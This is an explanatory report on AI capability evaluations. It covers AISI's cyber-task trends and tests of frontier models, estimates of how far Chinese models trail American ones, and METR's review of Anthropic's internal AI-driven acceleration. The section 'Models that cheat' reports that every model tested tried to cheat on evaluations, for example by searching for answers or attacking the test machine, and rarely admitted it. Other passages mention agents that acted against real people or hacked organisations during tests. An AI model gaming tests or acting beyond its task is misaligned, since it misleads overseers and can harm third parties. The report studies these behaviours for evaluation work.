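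| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 58 times |

To check how much the February estimate depends on individual models, AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn. The results all fell between 4.1 and 5.0 months (the two rows in the table), well short of eight months.

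AISI published the February estimate about three months after making it. The two trends diverge by only about 20% over three months, so the delay alone mattered little. The greater risk was to anyone who used the eight-month figure to plan a year or two ahead. People who have to prepare for future models will use AISI's curve as a prediction, although AISI warns that it describes past results and isn't one.

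Progress may have sped up by less than the fall in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months suggests. The Trends Report follows cyber tasks back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The report's task lengths also came from experts' estimates, whereas the figures AISI published in May include measurements of how long people took. Even within a single study, a later starting date can shorten the doubling time. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, published by The Decoder, describes a study that the safety research firm Lyptus Research carried out with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

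Two other estimates support the faster rate for the recent period. AISI got a doubling time of 4.2 months when it applied its own calculation to METR's software results, and Lyptus got 5.7 months. All three estimates are therefore between four and six months. They aren't fully independent, since they all use METR's method and could share its weaknesses, but an eight-month doubling time looks too slow for the period since 2024.

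Cyber capabilities may be improving even faster than either trend suggests. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and both did substantially better than the trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### Two checkpoints under one name

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings six days later. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to the model for safety testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower.

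AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In the results it published in May, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

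The statement that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower became false within weeks, although Anthropic had not announced a new model. Readers therefore need to know which checkpoint AISI tested, not just the product name. Even in April, the statement was a weak basis for conclusions about industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Early access makes the problem worse because the developer may keep changing the model after testing ends. Testers who wait for the release can be more confident that they tested the version customers use.

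### Tasks that are too short and networks without defenders

By May, even the longest of AISI's short tasks were not long enough to measure the best models. METR had the same problem with its own tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

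The long tasks also have the fewest human timings. If the experts who estimated their length were wrong, the error would mainly affect the results for the newest models and could change the slope of the trend.

The simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. It added in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

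### Models that cheat

AISI, like METR, found that models cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), it reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. It used another language model to look for cheating in records of the tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model.

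| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. They include failed attempts. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters more.

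AISI has people read the records behind the results it publishes to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. To the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating. Questioning the models wouldn't save much of this work, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI also can't rely on the reasoning the models write down while working. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, according to The Decoder.

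Checking by hand takes time, so cheating delays results and makes them less certain. AISI warns that outside testers may not be able to check their results thoroughly if developers release models faster and expect quick answers.

### What a pause does to a trend

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in which AI agents went outside their task and acted against real people. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, that it could resume most of its testing.

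A gap of this kind has little effect on the estimated trend by itself. AISI fits its curve only to the most capable models at each date, and leaving out any one of them moved the February estimate by less than a month. AISI can also test a missed model later if the developer still offers it. Meanwhile, the published figures get older, and on the 4.7-month doubling trend, time horizons grow by about a third in two months.

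Changes in the tests are harder to correct for. Before resuming, AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidered the design of its tests. If these changes made measured time horizons 30% shorter, a real 5.9-fold improvement over a year would appear as only a 4.1-fold improvement between a test before the pause and one after it. The doubling time would appear to have lengthened from 4.7 months to 5.9, although progress had not slowed. Rerunning some older models under the new conditions, as METR did when it changed its tasks, would let AISI estimate the effect and adjust for it.

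The White House's request to withhold models may have distorted the trend more than the pause did. A pause delays tests of whichever models come out during it, but a government or developer that restricts access for security reasons is more likely to hold back the strongest models. Leaving those out makes the trend look too slow.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, addresses some of the weaknesses in earlier networks. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped to review it. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

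Two models had already done so by 1 December, when the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
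| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Part of the difficulty is that such a test takes time to build. On the February trend, models' time horizons roughly double in five months, so a network well beyond today's models may be within reach of the models available by the time it is built.

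Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much. By recording time and cost, AISI can keep comparing models after they have saturated a test, although cost also depends on what the developer charges.

A setup error made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, by giving the models access to some internal systems at the start, though no login details (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network. There was still no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one protective feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. For the tests, OpenAI had disabled the safeguards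 that block such attacks in the public versions of the models.

On the other hand, a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the results. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the models can do in this network, but not on their success against a typical company, whose defences are stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

AISI published its results 14 days after the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra and 89 days after that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so early access did not lead to results being published at release.

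### How the government has used the findings

In its factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government said it planned to use evidence from the Trends Report in policy decisions and in its work with AI developers, which use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI's staff also work with the NCSC and national security officials. The factsheet doesn't identify a decision that a test result changed.

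In October 2026 Narayan announced that ministers would lead an urgent effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. He also promised changes to a cyber-security bill and a joint project by AISI, the NCSC and another department on how to contain AI agents that get out of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the joint project followed a series of cases in which models hacked organisations during tests. Here, accidents during testing seem to have influenced policy more directly than the scores did.

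According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the Prime Minister had AISI's Zero Energy results before his speech on keeping AI under human control, which he gave the day before they were published. Nobody has shown that the results changed what he said.

The NCSC's response is the clearest documented use of the institute's findings. According to Engadget, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. On the 4.7-month trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown about fivefold between the end of 2025 and the day the NCSC gave that advice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also acknowledged that the NCSC's recommended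 precautions, such as taking old systems offline, were not new, though organisations needed to adopt them more urgently than before.

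## How far Chinese models trail American ones: estimates from testing

Evaluators also use capability tests to compare countries. American officials want to know how many months Chinese developers are behind, because this helps them judge whether export controls work and how long American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Estimates published in 2026 range from three months to a year.

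### The assumption that R1 upset

On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. Before 2025, many people in Washington thought China was years behind. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired a national commission on AI, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead, which now looks like an overestimate.

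In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone could download and run. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

In Epoch's data, Chinese models have never been less than four months behind American ones, so anyone who concluded that China had drawn level went too far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further, claiming that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, since downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, although downloads don't show what people did with the models. By contrast, Cloutier and colleagues think the Chinese models of summer 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do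 much of the coding work that Anthropic earns its money from.

In September 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". By July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of China's advances. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released that month, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index. It had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

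### Turning a score into months

A tester estimates the lag by scoring a Chinese model, finding the first leading American model to score as high, and counting the time between their releases. Suppose a Chinese model released on 24 April 2026 scored 153.4 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.45, so the lag would be 157 days, or about five months.

A Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. That fell between two leading American models, GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the lag in such cases. A tester can compare the Chinese model with the American model just above it, which makes the lag look too short, or the one just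 below it, which makes the lag look too long, or can fit a smooth line through the leading models. The table shows all three estimates for Kimi K2.6, using a straight line between the two American models instead of a full fit.

| Matching rule | Date of the American match | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model just above | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Straight line between the two | About 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
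| Leading model just below | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |

Without a smooth line, tiny differences in score can change the estimated gap by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6 and scored 149.94, just under GPT-5. Measured against the American model scoring just above each one, GLM-5.1 is eight months behind and Kimi K2.6 only five, although Chinese developers did not catch up by three months in those 13 days. scaling01 prefers the smooth line for this reason, but concedes that it can hide a sudden change of pace and that the estimate depends on the type of line.

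The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below GPT-5's score, and the high end is above the scores of all American models on sale that day. The average lag across many models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

A lag also describes only the day of release. Until a Chinese developer releases something better, it grows by a month every month.

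### CAISI's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of the UK's AISI and part of the Department of Commerce. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

| Model | Release | Report | Days | Closest American match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Not given |
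| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| Kimi K3 (cyber only) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Not given |

In its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two smaller OpenAI models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" is fair for those skills, but V3.1 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, at 89.0% and 89.8%. The report also came too late to settle the argument about R1, because CAISI compared it with American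 models several months newer.

CAISI also questioned DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. One American model did work similar to V3.1's for 35% less on average. By May 2026 the comparison was more favourable to DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. Some of its scores suggest that "modest" was an understatement. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

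The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first in the table to give a lag in months. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a formula like Epoch's, except that it works on individual tasks and has no slope. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, which means it had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

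### Public tests and unseen ones

CAISI found that V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report than on others. DeepSeek's results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
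| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |

One possible explanation is that Chinese developers train their models for well-known tests. They have a reason to. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, notes that Z.ai's benchmark rankings directly affect its share price. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so it may instead be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI's data can't separate the two explanations, but either would mean disappointing results for a buyer with an unfamiliar task.

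The choice of tests also affects the eight-month estimate by changing how much each test counts. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and this evaluation had only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning. The three tests in the bottom rows of the table therefore carried half the total weight across V4 Pro's nine results. The three mathematics tests shared a fifth of the weight and hardly separated the leading models, which all scored above 90% on them.

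CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it had set the model up properly. These steps matter because CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export rules, and the department's head presented CAISI's first report as a national victory. Outsiders still can't check PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, though CAISI has promised to describe it more fully.

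DeepSeek also claimed less for V4 than CAISI's comparison suggests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek's technical paper says V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's therefore differ by two to five months. CFR sees no evidence in V4 that China is narrowing the gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six may not reflect real progress, because the second evaluation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields. The estimate also depends on elicitation. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester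 who left it out would have reported a longer lag.

### Kimi K3 in seven days

CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results within a week, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

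The institutes did not give the lag in months, and their results would have made it hard to choose a single figure. Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, which suggests a lag of about five months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the network, came out only about three months before K3. K3 never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, so its results on that task could not be matched to those of an earlier American model.

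The institutes assessed K3 quickly, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They therefore estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and that estimate has a wider error range than those for the other models.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese | General | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
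| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, start of 2025 | Open | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Open | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American, so the lag for open models can differ from the lag for Chinese ones. Meta's Llama models were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024, which helped keep the open lag shorter than the Chinese one. By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight cover largely the same developers. Most of the difference between the two estimates must come from the tests and the matching rules.

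Epoch's figures show how much the rule can matter. Alongside the four-month lag, Epoch reports an average gap of eight points for open models since January 2026. But American developers took eight and a half months to gain eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This mismatch can arise when progress comes in jumps. Just after a jump, the leading model may be many points ahead of an open model that matches an American model only a few months old.

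AISI's estimates cover only cyber skills. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the gap had narrowed since the start of 2025 and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so for security, a short lag matters more than who is in the lead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 near the top of AISI's range, but it uses a different index, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

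These estimates all use release dates, so they leave out the time that developers keep a finished model to themselves. If an American company used a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company did so for one month, the real lag would be two months longer than the release dates imply.

Coverage of such estimates often leaves out their scope. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, describes an Epoch finding about GLM-5.3 as a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence", but the figure appears to be Barry's for cyber skills. The article warns that the lag could reach nine months, up from the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September. An earlier Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reduced Mozilla's range to a single number.

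Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese model 3% behind, a record low. That model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public test, against 83.4 for the best American model. The next month, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. A new American model and a change in the index explain some of the difference between the two gaps, but each gap alone would give a very different impression of how far Chinese models trail.

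### How the estimates enter policy

Officials have used the estimates to support policies they already favoured. Lutnick cited CAISI's first report as evidence that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, took the narrowing LiveBench gap as a reason to doubt that export controls on chips can preserve the American lead. But a narrow gap doesn't show that the controls have failed, because it might have been narrower without them.

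The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware links the change to a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed rather than to any estimate of the lag. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If that is right, the tighter rules may soon affect the lag.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar charge against Moonshot. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak cyber results support his charge, but they are poor evidence for it because a model trained without distillation could also be weak at cyber tasks.

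The length of the lead matters most directly to proposals for slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On that reasoning, CAISI's estimate would allow a slowdown twice as long as Epoch's would. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks many people are still reacting to the shock of R1, and that better measurements won't reassure them.

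Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 3 to 12 months. Faster assessments might be more useful to policymakers, and the report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The Kimi K3 test took more than twice that long and covered only cyber skills, so a three-day assessment would probably have to be even narrower, unless the developer gave CAISI the model early.

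## Anthropic's unreleased models and METR's review from inside the company

Release dates give no information about models that a developer has finished but not released. In autumn 2026 METR saw the scores of three such models at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their codenames were Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic had therefore kept Model 2 unreleased for more than three months when METR published its findings on 5 November.

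METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI to develop them. If so, assessments of those models go out of date about twice as fast.

### When a developer has to assess its models again

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its released models and any internal ones that add significantly to the risk. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and in the February rewrite it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

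The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must update its report on a model if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. Developers are also expected to assess risks during development, but they don't have to send a report on a model that stays inside the company.

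California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal models most directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are not made public, but developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it.

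At the usual pace, the lead on Epoch's index could change three times in the six months before a European update is due.

### Two Risk Reports and a system card

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

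Much of the other evidence was private, including Anthropic's tests of research skills and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview a month before METR published it.

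Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological threats after discovering an eleven-month gap in its safety filters. That rating had been wrong from the start, rather than going out of date, because Anthropic did not know about the gap. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

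The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had saturated its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled its speed.

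A factor of two matters because Anthropic has made it a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company crosses it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

METR later compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data. The public statement was true, but readers could equally have taken it to mean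 a factor of 1.3.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluation to 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so the evaluation lag was zero. METR's time horizon for the model came 59 days later. METR's page lists 15 such evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

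When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

By then METR had begun a much deeper investigation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its findings a week later, far faster than most academics could.

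thezvi, who quotes METR's report at length, sets out what Anthropic provided. METR saw:

- benchmark scores for the unreleased models, with sample tasks
- data on the computing power Anthropic used for training and how efficiently it used it
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- counts of code, and spending on AI agents
- surveys of how much AI helped each team

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic kept some subjects out of the interviews and withheld a few other things it considered too sensitive.

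Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch's index, which METR calls AECI. Because Anthropic calculates the scores itself, it can include models that nobody else has. METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's illustration of this increase, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

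The figure of 1.9 compares two rates of progress, so it doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable. Suppose an index had been rising by 12 points a year, close to the recent rate of Epoch's index. At 1.9 times that rate, it would rise by nearly 23 points a year. If a developer then held a model back for three months, the public would be almost six points behind, compared with three at the old rate.

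Faster progress would also make measurements that grow exponentially go out of date sooner. If the length of task that models can complete had been doubling every seven months, progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten the doubling time to 3.7 months. After nine months, models could then complete tasks about 5.4 times as long as the last result showed, instead of 2.4 times.

Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which reflects only the scatter in the scores and not the possibility that the index measures the wrong things.

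### Why the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August data | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's review, November | 1.9 |

All of these figures are compatible with METR's interval, so the differences between them may not mean much. Infobae reports that METR got 1.9, where Anthropic had got 1.7 for the Haiku card, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

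A few models can make that much difference because the new trend covers only a year, and the latest models, at the end of the line, have the most influence on its slope. On the imaginary index that used to rise by 12 points a year, progress at 1.7 times the old rate would add 20.4 points in a year, and progress at 1.9 times would add 22.8, a difference of only 2.4 points. Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model, Kimi K2.6, was almost 11 points wide.

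thezvi argues that the scores of Anthropic's later internal models rule out the possibility that the company made one large advance with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He says anyone who saw only the public models could have reached that conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from computing power. Anthropic uses more of it for training every year, but steady growth would have helped just as much before October 2025 as after. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it hadn't.

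Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it doubts these causes can explain why the faster pace lasted, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today.

Some of the evidence for this is public. According to Rodriguez, the faster pace began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, for instance by making it easy to try many ideas. One researcher said, "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but staff saw early signs that it might soon.

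The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic was right in August. The company compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate without it. The effect of AI alone would then be

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

So METR could be right that progress had nearly doubled even if Anthropic is also right that AI had not doubled it. The calculation is rough, partly because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

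METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas, and found no convincing evidence of any. It isn't confident in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion from the public version.

### Automation ratings, code counts and staff estimates

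Anthropic publishes one measure of its own, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

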